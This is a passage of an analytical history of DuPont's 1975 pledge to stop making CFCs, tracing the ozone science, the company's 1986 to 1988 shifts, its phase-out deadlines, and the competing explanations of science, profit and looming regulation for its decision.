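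DuPont's pledge did not specify how much ozone loss would count. At the task force's rate, even a 2 to 4 percent loss of ozone would mean 12,000 to 24,000 extra skin cancers a year. Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* adds that the Academy's later studies roughly halved the estimate of ozone loss but suggested that a given loss would do more biological harm than scientists had thought.

Even so, DuPont could reasonably have argued in 1984 that the evidence suggested a health hazard but did not yet "show" one. Industry had made fewer CFCs than forecast. In 1980 the Rand Corporation, a research institute working for the EPA, had expected American production to grow by 7 percent a year, and the EPA expected about 9 percent abroad. But world output stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Modelers had also begun to include other gases. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows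 the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane also offsets some of the damage. With these gases rising, some models predicted almost no change in total ozone.

This defense does not cover 1979 and 1980, when the forecasts were at their highest and DuPont still opposed restrictions. Its position changed little whether the evidence got stronger or weaker, which suggests that the Academy's estimates had little influence on it. DuPont did respond to the lower forecasts by suspending its research on substitutes.

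### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica was dropping sharply every spring. Ozone levels were 5 to 30 percent lower than in 1957 to 1973, depending on the season. One model in the 1985 assessment showed a loss there of only 2 to 3 percent. Johnston and colleagues had nearly finished their chapter and could do little more than note the news "with great interest."

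The discovery also tested the industry's early warning system. Andersen and colleagues say that several Antarctic stations had recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, the year the trade association told the UNEP committee that its system made delay safe. No one at the stations published those readings at the time or checked them with other stations. The trend analysts were looking for a change in the global average, so their method was poorly suited to finding a deep seasonal loss over one continent.

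Scientists had finally measured a loss of ozone, but this did not settle the argument. Farman blamed CFCs, but as Andersen and colleagues point out, there was no proof yet of the cause. Other scientists suspected natural changes in the polar atmosphere. Anyone who asks for a measured loss is likely to ask next for proof of its cause, and that proof took another two years.

The Antarctic ozone hole did not clearly meet the wording of the 1975 pledge either, because the pledge concerned a hazard to health and almost nobody lives in Antarctica. But the hole weakened DuPont's argument that there was plenty of time, which relied on models that had badly underestimated the ozone loss over Antarctica, the only place where a large loss had appeared.

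### DuPont's own assessment

By the mid-1980s the other half of DuPont's case was also failing. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had made up for the lost spray-can business, and world CFC output was back at its mid-1970s level. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's scientists could see this in the industry's production figures, and people in the business expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely.

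In June 1986 Joe Steed and Mac McFarland began a systematic review of the science at DuPont. Steed, a chemical physicist, was the Freon division's environmental manager, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist the company had hired a few years before. They used models and assumptions similar to those of the 1985 international assessment and tried a range of scenarios for future production. In almost all the scenarios, growth in CFC production led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

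DuPont already had some of this information because one of its scientists, A. Owens, had run one of the six simpler models in the 1985 assessment. One test case had roughly the amount of chlorine that 80 percent of releases at the time would eventually put in the stratosphere, along with twice as much methane and somewhat more nitrous oxide. For that case, DuPont's model gave an ozone loss of 3.1 percent. With about twice the releases at the time, it gave 7.2 percent. By the task force's rule, the lower figure would mean nearly 19,000 extra skin cancers a year. The test did not include the cooling effect of more carbon dioxide, which would have reduced the loss.

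DuPont announced that September that it now supported an international agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions, in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, director of its Freon division. It said science could not specify a safe rate of growth, and that all the models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times the current level. At 3 percent growth a year, emissions would triple in about 37 years. But DuPont also said that "no immediate hazard to health or the environment exists" at current levels.

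DuPont's statement said that measurements showed "no persistent change in total global atmospheric ozone over the last 20 years," and did not mention the hole. The claim was defensible because it referred only to the global total. When the journal *Environmental Conservation* printed the statement, its editor added a footnote to the quoted sentence, referring readers to a comment by Rowland and a statement from an American expedition that had gone to study the hole.

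A DuPont spokesman apparently gave a different explanation. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Montague, 1986), an article in an environmental newsletter, reports that he attributed the company's change of position to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and to a 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole. If the report is accurate, he came close to admitting that half of the 1975 condition had been met. But the newsletter was paraphrasing him, and the official statement did not go nearly as far.

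### Why this did not count as meeting the condition

DuPont's management had now accepted its own scientists' conclusion that continued growth in CFCs would significantly deplete the ozone layer. The company's statement listed skin cancer among the possible consequences. It is hard to see how "reputable evidence" could exclude this. Yet DuPont did not stop production or mention the pledge in the statement.

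DuPont avoided the pledge's condition partly by adding a word. In 1975 it had promised to act on a "health hazard", and in 1986 it denied that there was an "immediate" one. Nobody had claimed that the hazard was immediate. Molina and Rowland had warned of harm that would build up over decades. If only an immediate hazard counted, the pledge could hardly have applied to the theory that prompted it.

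DuPont could also argue, with more justification, that the danger came from growth, so a limit would remove it. Johnston and colleagues lent this some support when they found that with releases constant and the other gases rising, the simpler models showed only small changes in total ozone. But those models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. More detailed models, which distinguished the tropics from the poles, gave larger losses. With releases constant at the 1980 rate and the other gases unchanged, they predicted an eventual loss of about 9 percent in the temperate zones, where most of DuPont's customers lived. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, so a freeze would have slowed the damage without preventing it.

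DuPont also thought a worldwide limit was prudent because nobody could say what growth rate was safe, yet it thought stopping was unnecessary because nobody could say exactly how much harm current emissions would do. A company may reasonably want stronger evidence before taking the more drastic step. But in 1975 DuPont had set "reputable evidence" as its standard for stopping, and that does not mean certainty.

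DuPont's timetable had also changed. In 1975 it said definitive information would take three years. Eleven years later, after a great deal of research, it wrote that an adequate understanding was still "many more years" away and that key questions "could take decades". If the pledge required that kind of understanding, DuPont was now saying it would not have to keep its promise for a very long time, which readers of the ad could not have guessed in 1975.

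The limit resembled the EPA's 1980 proposal, a freeze followed by possible cuts, except that it would apply worldwide. This was an improvement, because the United States could achieve little alone. But DuPont accepted the idea six years late, by supporting a treaty that would also bind its competitors.

### The flights of 1987

The dispute over what caused the hole ended in the southern spring of 1987. In August and September, NASA and other agencies flew two research aircraft into the hole from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile. One was an ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane that can fly in the stratosphere. It carried instruments to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide, the compound that the industry's own research program had set out to measure in 1975.

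As the plane crossed into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred times its usual level. By mid-September, ozone was falling sharply in the same places where chlorine monoxide rose, often within a few kilometers. Natural air movements could not easily explain that match. Scientists also worked out that the models had failed to predict the hole because they left out reactions that take place on clouds in the polar stratosphere. These thin clouds form in the extreme cold of winter, and reactions on their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone as soon as the sun returns.

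After this, it was no longer reasonable to doubt that chlorine from CFCs could destroy much of the ozone over a whole region. The only objection DuPont had raised since 1975 that still had much force was that nobody had shown a loss over heavily populated areas. The Ozone Trends Panel reported such losses in March 1988.

On September 16, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The researchers announced their results about two weeks later. DuPont supported the treaty and continued to make CFCs.

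## The senators' letter of 1988 and what "stop" came to mean

By early 1988 DuPont supported a treaty that would halve CFC production, but it had not acted on its own promise to stop. In February three US senators wrote to remind the company of that promise. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the Los Angeles Times' reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican, instigated the letter and that Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, also signed it. The story does not name the third senator, who was probably David Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican. NJIT's chronology describes the letter as a request to stop making CFCs, so the senators apparently thought the evidence already met DuPont's condition.

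The letter had no legal force, but DuPont had reason to answer it politely. Stafford had testified about the Montreal Protocol to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on February 17, Baucus ran an environmental subcommittee, and Congress was considering bills that would cut CFCs faster than the treaty did. Stafford does not seem to have had the letter printed in the Congressional Record, since GovInfo's *Stafford, Robert T. (a Senator from Vermont)*, an index to the 1988 Record, lists other letters of his but not this one.

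### The chairman's reply

DuPont's chairman was now Richard Heckert, whom Irving Shapiro had sent to help draft the toxic substances law in 1976. Heckert replied on March 4. He reaffirmed the promise, though he could have said that it was out of date or had only ever been an advertisement. His wording differs from the original in several places, and *Du Pont*, the Greenpeace paper, quotes both versions.

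| | Ad of June 30, 1975 | Heckert's letter of March 4, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "health hazard" through ozone depletion | Use of the gases "poses a threat to health" |
| Evidence standard | "Reputable evidence" shows it | None in the commitment itself |
| Judge | None named | None named |
| Promised action | "Prepared to stop production" | A "commitment to stop production" |
| Gases covered | "Some fluorocarbons" | "Fully halogenated" CFCs |
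| Deadlines | None | None |

Some of the changes made the promise stronger. In 1975 DuPont had said only that it was "prepared" to stop, but Heckert called this a commitment. He also left out the words about reputable evidence, so DuPont would have to stop if CFCs threatened health, even if no one could show that they did. He added that under a long-established policy DuPont would not make any product unless people could make, use and dispose of it safely. That policy mentions health and also environmental quality, which the 1975 ad did not mention.

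The phrase "fully halogenated" narrowed the promise by explicitly excluding the less harmful CFC-22, which the ad had let DuPont judge for itself.

Heckert restated the commitment, then explained why DuPont would not act on it. He wrote that "at the moment" the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." This did not answer the senators' question. The commitment depended on whether CFCs threatened health, and a threat can exist even if people disagree about how sharply to cut emissions. In the passage Greenpeace quotes, Heckert does not say that CFCs pose no threat.

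In earlier statements, too, DuPont had denied something more extreme than the hazard it had named in 1975. In 1986 it denied that there was an "immediate" hazard. In 1987, according to Doyle, it told the Senate that there was "no imminent crisis" requiring the United States to regulate alone.

Heckert also wrote that there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. This was a new and much stricter demand, because someone would have to measure a loss and then work out what share of it CFCs had caused. Greenpeace cuts the quotation off there, so Heckert may have gone on to qualify it. As quoted, the statement is hard to reconcile with the 1987 flights, which had shown that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. NJIT's chronology adds that a scientific conference had confirmed the results in November. Heckert could have replied that the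 flights did not give a percentage, or that results from Antarctica were weak evidence about the ozone over Delaware.

Official estimates of the harm were also large by then. In December 1987 the EPA had estimated that unchecked CFC emissions would cause 153 million extra cases of the common skin cancers among people then alive or born before 2075, about 3 million of them fatal (Ogden 1988, *The Montreal Protocol*, a law review comment). DuPont's best answer was that the treaty would keep emissions in check. But the treaty would do so by halving production, which most people would call a dramatic reduction.

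DuPont could have had better information than the senators. Mac McFarland, one of the two scientists behind its 1986 review, was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had been re-examining the world's ozone measurements since 1986. The panel was to report 11 days after Heckert wrote. It is unclear what McFarland had told Heckert by then, or was free to tell him. If Heckert knew what the panel had found, he chose the words "at the moment" carefully. If he did not, he was judging the evidence without the most important new findings, which one of his own employees had helped produce.

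### A vote and a press conference

On March 14 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). Only Mexico had ratified it earlier. The treaty would freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels by 1993 and 50 percent by 1999. It would take effect in January 1989 if at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it by then.

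Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the treaty historic partly because governments were controlling a major industry before anyone had been harmed. The Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988) printed his remark on the same page as news that ozone was already disappearing.

On March 15, the day after the vote, the NASA scientist Robert Watson presented the Ozone Trends Panel's results at a press conference. More than 100 scientists had taken part. Earlier reviews had mostly surveyed published papers, but the panel reanalyzed the readings from satellites and ground stations. It also allowed for the solar cycle and other natural swings, which had been the main obstacle to detecting a small loss of ozone.

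The panel found that average ozone over the Northern Hemisphere was 1.7 to 3 percent lower in 1986 than in 1969. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent. According to Ogden, the annual figures applied to much of the United States, Canada, Western Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and the largest winter losses were over parts of Alaska and Scandinavia. South of latitude 60°S, ozone had fallen by about 5 percent since 1979.

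These losses were small next to the Antarctic hole, but they occurred over areas where hundreds of millions of people lived. Ogden cites an estimate that each 1 percent of ozone lost could cause 10,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States. At that rate, a lasting loss of 1.7 to 3 percent would mean 17,000 to 30,000 extra cases a year.

The loss also exceeded what the models had predicted. Over 17 years it averaged 1 to 1.8 percent per decade. The industry's trade association had said in 1981 that analysts could detect a trend about that small, so its "early warning system" was about as sensitive as claimed. But the loss was up to 17 years old by the time a special panel, after two years of work, found it in the data.

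The panel did not supply everything Heckert had asked for. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the northern loss as still "unexplained" when the panel reported. The panel had ruled out some natural causes, and the Antarctic flights had shown that chlorine could destroy ozone, but nobody had calculated what share of the loss over Europe or North America came from CFCs. Someone who took the March 4 letter literally could have kept waiting for that evidence.

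### The announcement of March 24

As soon as the panel's findings were public, McFarland and his colleague Joe Steed recommended to the head of the Freon division that DuPont cut back CFC production. They concluded that the world would have to eliminate nearly all CFC production to restore the stratosphere. Senior management agreed within days. On March 24, nine days after the press conference and 20 days after Heckert's letter, DuPont delivered a statement to the EPA and several members of Congress calling for a total phase-out.

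DuPont said the new findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50 percent cut would not prevent serious damage to the ozone layer. By its own analysis, ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the treaty, even if countries made the cuts in five years instead of ten.

The analysis raises a problem for Heckert's letter, because much of what the analysis required had been available since DuPont's own review in 1986. The main change in March 1988 was a measured loss of ozone over populated countries. In effect, DuPont had been applying the standard that the industry set out in 1980 and 1981, which was a measured loss, although neither the 1975 ad nor Heckert's restatement of the commitment mentions measurement.

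Most people outside the industry welcomed the news. A Senate aide called it "the last nail in the coffin for CFCs." Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, took it as a sign that substitutes would soon be available. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned for a spray-can ban in 1974, said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." Baucus, whose subcommittee was to hold hearings on ozone the following week, called the decision very responsible and urged DuPont to press its competitors to follow.

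Competitors were less impressed. Mike Harris of the British producer ICI said it had been clear for some time that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear. His claim has some merit, since DuPont had accepted in 1986 that a worldwide limit would lead to substitutes. But ICI had an interest in making its rival's announcement look ordinary, and until that week no treaty or public statement of its own had committed DuPont to giving up more than half its production.

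By then, according to the Los Angeles Times, people generally saw the senators' letter as an embarrassment for DuPont because the company was proud of its environmental reputation. Company officials said that the letter had not affected the decision. On the day of the announcement they called on several senators to explain the new policy, but left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The snub suggests that the letter had annoyed them, but it does not show whether the letter influenced their decision.

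### A goal without a date

In 1975 DuPont said it was prepared to stop production, and on March 4, 1988, it said it had a commitment to do so. On March 24, when it finally accepted that the treaty was not enough, it set "as its goal an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. This wording was in one way the weakest of the three, since a company can miss a goal without breaking a promise, but it was the only one that came with a decision to act.

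The statement gave no date for the end of production. DuPont officials said they hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, because it would take that long to test the new chemicals for toxicity and build plants to make them. NJIT's chronology describes DuPont as promising to stop "as substitutes become available", a condition the 1975 ad did not include. DuPont may not have meant this as a strict condition, because it also warned that if substitutes were late, people might have to put up with "changes in everyday living", such as redesigned office buildings that let in a breeze. That warning makes sense only if CFCs might run out before substitutes were ready.

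American manufacturers built 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, all of which used CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was relying mainly on a substitute called 134a, which contains no chlorine and so does not attack ozone. Steed said it looked good but there were no guarantees. The company had recently tested a promising replacement for a CFC used to clean electronics, but before the two-year test was over, biologists advised against counting on it because it was so toxic to laboratory animals. If DuPont had closed its plants in March 1988, it would have cut off about a quarter of the world's CFC supply with no substitute ready for most refrigerators and car air conditioners.

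But DuPont was partly responsible for that. It had identified several candidate substitutes by 1979 and then, according to a Harvard Business School case study quoted by Doyle, spent "practically nothing" on them from 1981 to 1985. That pause was about as long as the five years Steed needed in 1988. If the company had continued its research, it might have finished much of the testing by the time the ozone panel reported. A promise to stop making a product is worth more if the company prepares to stop while the evidence is still coming in, which DuPont did in the late 1970s but not in the early 1980s.

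Other companies did set a date for a phase-out. In April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the 15 makers of foam food containers that still used the most destructive CFCs agreed to switch by the end of the year and to sign agreements saying so. Their task was much easier than DuPont's, because they bought CFCs rather than made them and a substitute was already on sale. But DuPont could still have named a year and explained what might delay it.

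DuPont did so within months. Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company was committed to ending production of fully halogenated CFCs "by the turn of the century", according to the article's abstract. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) also gives 1988 as the year DuPont promised to leave the business by 2000. That deadline was faster than the transition of 20 to 30 years that DuPont had preferred before the Montreal talks, but it was about 25 years after the original pledge.

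### Which gases and which countries

Like Heckert's letter, the phase-out covered only fully halogenated CFCs. DuPont planned to keep selling CFC-22 and to introduce other compounds of its type, which became known as HCFCs. Doyle reports that some observers suspected the industry had invented these categories to protect its next products. The suspicion seems unfair as far as the chemistry goes, since the federal task force had already suggested CFC-22 as a replacement in 1975.

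The suspicion about DuPont's commercial motives is more reasonable. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and it resisted limits on them. In January 1990 its spokesman Dwight Bedsole asked a House subcommittee to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could soon do the job. DuPont argued that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs and keep customers using CFCs longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which included an eventual ban on CFC-22. In 1991 DuPont accepted rules for the HCFCs that did the most damage to ozone but defended others such as HCFC-123, which does less than 2 percent as much damage as CFC-12.

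Selling HCFCs did not clearly break the 1975 pledge, which covered only "the offending compounds." Limiting the phase-out to some countries is harder to reconcile with the pledge. On April 27, 1992, DuPont said in a full-page New York Times ad that it would stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible" in the "US and other developed countries." Greenpeace treats the ad as evidence that DuPont meant to dump an obsolete product on poor countries, which the Montreal Protocol allowed to keep using CFCs until 2010.

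Governments had also set the longer deadline to get developing countries to join the treaty. Those countries had argued that they had not caused the problem, because industrialized countries consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs. But the treaty only allowed DuPont to sell CFCs in developing countries and did not require it to. A molecule of CFC-12 does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it leaks from a refrigerator in Ohio or one in India, so the wording of the 1975 pledge did not justify the exception.

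### From 2000 to 1996

For two years after the announcement, DuPont fought attempts to speed up the phaseout. Governments meeting in Helsinki in 1989 called for an end to CFCs by 2000, the date DuPont had already chosen. When the Senate considered a quicker schedule, DuPont opposed it and sent its Freon customers a "Call to Action" urging them to do the same. In January 1990 it testified that moving the deadline up to July 1, 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry warnings about regulation.

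DuPont had some reason to be cautious. It did not yet know whether its substitutes would pass their safety tests, and its customers had billions of dollars of equipment that ran on CFCs. Many of these customers had been its political allies for a decade and were upset that it had announced the phase-out without them. A legal deadline would also apply whether or not the substitutes worked.

Another, weaker argument was that other producers would fill any gap DuPont left. This might have been true in 1988, but once the Montreal freeze took effect, each producer had a limit based on its 1986 output. If DuPont had made less, total production would have fallen unless the company transferred its unused allowance to another producer, which Ogden notes the treaty permitted.

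Meanwhile DuPont's output stayed high. Doyle puts its production of CFC-11, CFC-12 and HCFC-22 at about 460 million pounds in 1990, compared with about 450 million pounds of CFCs in 1977. The two figures may not cover the same gases, and the 1990 figure includes HCFC-22, which DuPont was not planning to give up. Even so, they are not evidence that DuPont had made deep cuts in the first two years.

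Edgar Woolard, who had succeeded Heckert, told an interviewer that year that in his opinion "it has not been proven that CFCs are harmful to the ozone." He thought there was "a fairly good probability" that they were, and that the company had to deal with it. By 1990 few atmospheric scientists would have put it so weakly. But if Woolard meant what he said, DuPont was ending a $600-million-a-year business because of probable harm. The 1975 pledge could always have been read as a promise to stop if harm was probable, and DuPont could have adopted that reading when the Academy reported in 1976 or 1979.

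In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. By then DuPont's customers were starting to move faster than DuPont. The company had expected electronics firms to wait for a chemical to replace CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards. Instead IBM turned to warm soapy water, AT&T used compounds from orange rinds, and other companies found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. One manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his firm preferred to move at its own pace because "the writing was on the wall." Johnson Wax had done much the same in 1975. In January 1991 General Motors committed to using 134a in the air conditioners of its 1994 cars.

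In 1991, DuPont blocked a shareholder resolution asking it to end CFC production by 1995. That October, after the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, the company moved its own deadline forward to 1996, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*. It would also stop making halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, by 1994. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont executives encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the official schedule.

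In October 1991 DuPont set itself roughly the deadline it had called severely disruptive 21 months earlier. Its 1990 testimony may have been an honest forecast that proved wrong because substitutes improved. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that the high price of substitutes was not a major problem, because CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or a car, and DuPont had known in 1990 how small that part was.

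### When production ended

After 1991, legal requirements matched DuPont's own commitments and then became stricter. On February 11, 1992, the White House announced that the United States would move its phase-out deadline up to the end of 1995 without waiting for other countries (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances*). That November, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the same date, according to the EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*.

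By 1993 DuPont planned to stop production even earlier, at the end of 1994, but this time the government reportedly asked it to keep producing CFC-12. About 150 million American cars and light trucks had air conditioners that used the gas, and no substitute would work in them unless they were modified. Officials worried about what drivers would have to pay if supplies ran short. Two days after the 1988 announcement, the Los Angeles Times had reported a car industry analyst's warning that a quick phase-out could create problems for owners of older cars. Repair shops were already looking into recycling CFCs instead of venting them into the air.

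The request makes it harder to say that DuPont was simply dragging its feet. By the end, the company was willing to stop a year before the law required, but the agency responsible for protecting the ozone layer apparently preferred that it continue. The request also shows a gap in the original pledge, since DuPont had never said what it would do if the public, or the government on the public's behalf, wanted it to keep making CFCs.

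Ordinary production of CFCs in the United States and other developed countries ended on December 31, 1995, the legal deadline, though DuPont may have closed some of its plants sooner. It is less clear when DuPont last made CFCs in a developing country, where production could lawfully continue for years.

DuPont's announcement came nearly 12 years and 9 months after the 1975 ad. The American deadline for ending production came 7 years and 9 months later, about 20 and a half years after the ad. Counting from the congressional hearings of December 1974 adds about six months to each total. DuPont therefore spent roughly three-fifths of the time deciding whether the evidence was good enough and two-fifths winding production down. A deadline for stopping would have shortened only the second period. The first lasted so long because there was no deadline for judging the evidence, apart from the three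 years that DuPont said in 1975 the research would take.

According to Linden, the world's manufacturers produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978, when those three years ended, and 1988. That is more than all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that producers outside the Soviet bloc had made before DuPont first gave its promise.

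## Why DuPont quit, and how much the pledge counted

In March 1988 DuPont took only days to give up a product it had defended for almost 14 years. The company says new science changed its mind. Other explanations are the profit it expected from substitutes, the stricter American laws that Congress was considering, and the damage that breaking a public promise would have done to its reputation. Business schools still argue about the decision. INSEAD's teaching case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks students why the company didn't act in the 1970s and whether its strategy is worth copying.

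The causes are hard to separate, because by 1988 all of them favored the same decision. But each would have left somewhat different traces.

| Main cause | When DuPont should have moved | What its managers should have discussed | What producers without such a pledge should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| New science | Soon after strong new findings, whatever the politics | Ozone measurements and forecasts | Quit too, once they accepted the findings |
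| Profit from substitutes | Once it had promising substitutes and limits on cheap CFCs | Prices, market share and new plants | Quit if they had substitutes to sell, and resisted if not |
| Stricter US law | When new restrictions looked likely | Bills in Congress and the EPA's plans | Quit in the United States, held on abroad |
| The pledge | When the evidence met its condition, or when someone demanded that DuPont keep its word | The promise and the cost of breaking it | Held on longer than DuPont |

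### New science

The dates support the company on one point, since the big change between Heckert's letter and the announcement 20 days later was the Ozone Trends Panel's report. The senators' letter cannot have produced the decision alone, because Heckert had already written back to refuse. The outlook for substitutes probably did not change much in so short a time either.

DuPont has told the story this way ever since. Heckert later said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act." McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told a House committee that DuPont had relied on the panel's report and acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. McFarland had sat on the panel. He did not mention the 1975 pledge, but he was testifying about improvements to the treaty and had little reason to bring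 up a promise that DuPont had been slow to keep.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, also gives scientists much of the credit, though he puts less weight on any single finding. He conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990 and describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who wanted CFCs regulated. By his account, they persuaded individuals and gained a say in decisions. Their influence on DuPont and the US government then changed the situation for everyone else. McFarland's career shows how this could work. He had studied ozone at a federal agency before joining DuPont in 1983, so in 1988 the company had an employee who knew the panel's data and could tell his managers whether to believe it.

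Still, new science explains when DuPont acted better than it explains why the company was willing to act. When the Academy published its worst forecast in December 1979, DuPont responded by helping to organize the opposition. The 1988 findings also left room for argument. *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation* (Svoboda 1996) reports that the panel said the ozone loss over the middle latitudes "may be wholly or in part" due to trace gases, chiefly CFCs. In 1980, DuPont would probably have quoted such a phrase as a reason to wait.

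Not every producer responded to the findings by quitting. Svoboda writes about Dow Chemical, which made 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a cleaning solvent that also carries chlorine to the ozone layer. In June 1990, more than two years after the panel reported, Dow was still defending the solvent. Senior EPA officials had been suggesting that the industry freeze production and propose its own phase-out schedule, and environmental groups had named Dow in a "Who's Who of Ozone Depleters".

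Dow is the closest comparison to DuPont that made no pledge, but their situations differed in other ways. Dow's solvent breaks down much sooner in the air than CFCs do, and the Montreal Protocol did not yet cover it. Dow also expected to sell more of it for a while as other chemicals left the market. Dow may have kept making the solvent because it had promised nothing, or because it had more to lose by stopping.

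### Profit from substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to financial motives. After the American spray-can ban, DuPont and its US rivals had too many CFC plants and could not raise prices, which stayed flat for more than a decade when adjusted for inflation. Large customers demanded discounts. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and only a few companies had the skill and capital to make them.

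Nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were on sale. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." A worldwide limit on CFCs would remove that obstacle. DuPont came close to saying this in September 1986, in the statement where it first supported a limit. It wrote that neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" for substitutes, but that with incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

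European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that many observers saw the new policy as a gamble on the company's strength in research. DuPont revived its work on substitutes that year. It committed more than $30 million to the work in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, making the program the largest of its kind in the industry.

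The commercial explanation fits 1986 well. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made the real decision then and only sped it up in March 1988. If they are right, the DuPont executives' denials that they talked about money in 1988 matter less. Dwight Bedsole, the company's spokesman, testified that "not one time that week" had anyone discussed the financial effect of the decision. This may well be true, but it covers a single week. DuPont's managers had been thinking about the market for substitutes for two years and did not need to work it out again. Bedsole was also speaking in January 1990, when DuPont was asking Congress for a slower phase-out and lenient treatment of HCFCs.

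DuPont's move from supporting a 50 percent cut to giving up CFCs entirely is harder to explain on commercial grounds. The treaty already created a market for substitutes, and it would have let DuPont go on selling CFCs at rising prices as supplies shrank. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits from the treaty and the resulting shortages. DuPont's CFC business had been weak but was recovering when the company decided to give it up. A Wall Street analyst told the newspaper that DuPont's profits from CFCs had been 50 percent higher in 1987 than in 1986.

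The substitutes were also unproven. The Los Angeles Times warned that if 134a failed its toxicity tests, DuPont might have to start again and could lose its lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

But DuPont risked less than this suggests. It soon set the end date at about 2000, which left it a decade to sell scarce CFCs while its announcement gave customers notice to prepare for alternatives. The same analyst expected the commitment to be good business.

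Other large producers also acted in ways consistent with a profit motive. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of negotiations. But within months of the signing, 13 CFC makers from around the world began pooling their safety tests of substitutes, and Atochem was soon working on new compounds with the American producer Allied-Signal. By August 1988, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt had said that they too would leave the CFC business, though they gave no date. The likely losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the new chemicals.

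There is no sign that Atochem, Allied-Signal or Pennwalt had ever made a promise like DuPont's, so a company did not need a pledge to reach the same decision. That doesn't quite prove that DuPont would have decided as it did in March 1988 without its pledge, because Allied-Signal and Pennwalt were following the world's largest producer, whose announcement had changed what customers and legislators expected of them.

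### The prospect of stricter laws

In 1986 Joe Steed of DuPont and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobbying alliance, believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted decisively first. DuPont preferred a treaty, which would be milder and also bind its European competitors. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont officials again saw in 1988 that the panel's findings would soon lead to faster regulation. By that summer, a bill to cut CFCs by 95 percent by 1996 was before a Senate committee.

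DuPont's research on substitutes is better evidence that it responded to the prospect of regulation. The company funded this work in the late 1970s, when the EPA was restricting CFCs, and revived it in 1986, when new restrictions looked likely. Linden writes that DuPont nearly stopped the research in between, shortly after Ronald Reagan's election, because no further regulation seemed likely. DuPont itself blamed the market. The lower forecasts of ozone loss could also explain the halt, but the first of them to get much attention appeared in October 1981, nearly a year after the election. DuPont's chemists may have expected them, though, because laboratories were already revising the reaction rates.

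If Linden has the date right, politics explains DuPont's decision to quit better than science does. It also explains why the frightening forecast of 1979 did not make DuPont more cooperative.

In March 1988, no law required a complete phase-out, and the administration had not asked for one. The Senate had just approved a treaty that would only halve production. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, first called for a complete phase-out that September, six months after DuPont did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DuPont's announcement had probably made this easier for him.

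DuPont announced a complete phase-out with a comfortable date, which is just what a company might well have done to head off a 1996 deadline. It then spent two years fighting that deadline. DuPont had good reason to expect tighter rules, and its announcement helped bring them about.

### The pledge and the wish to be first

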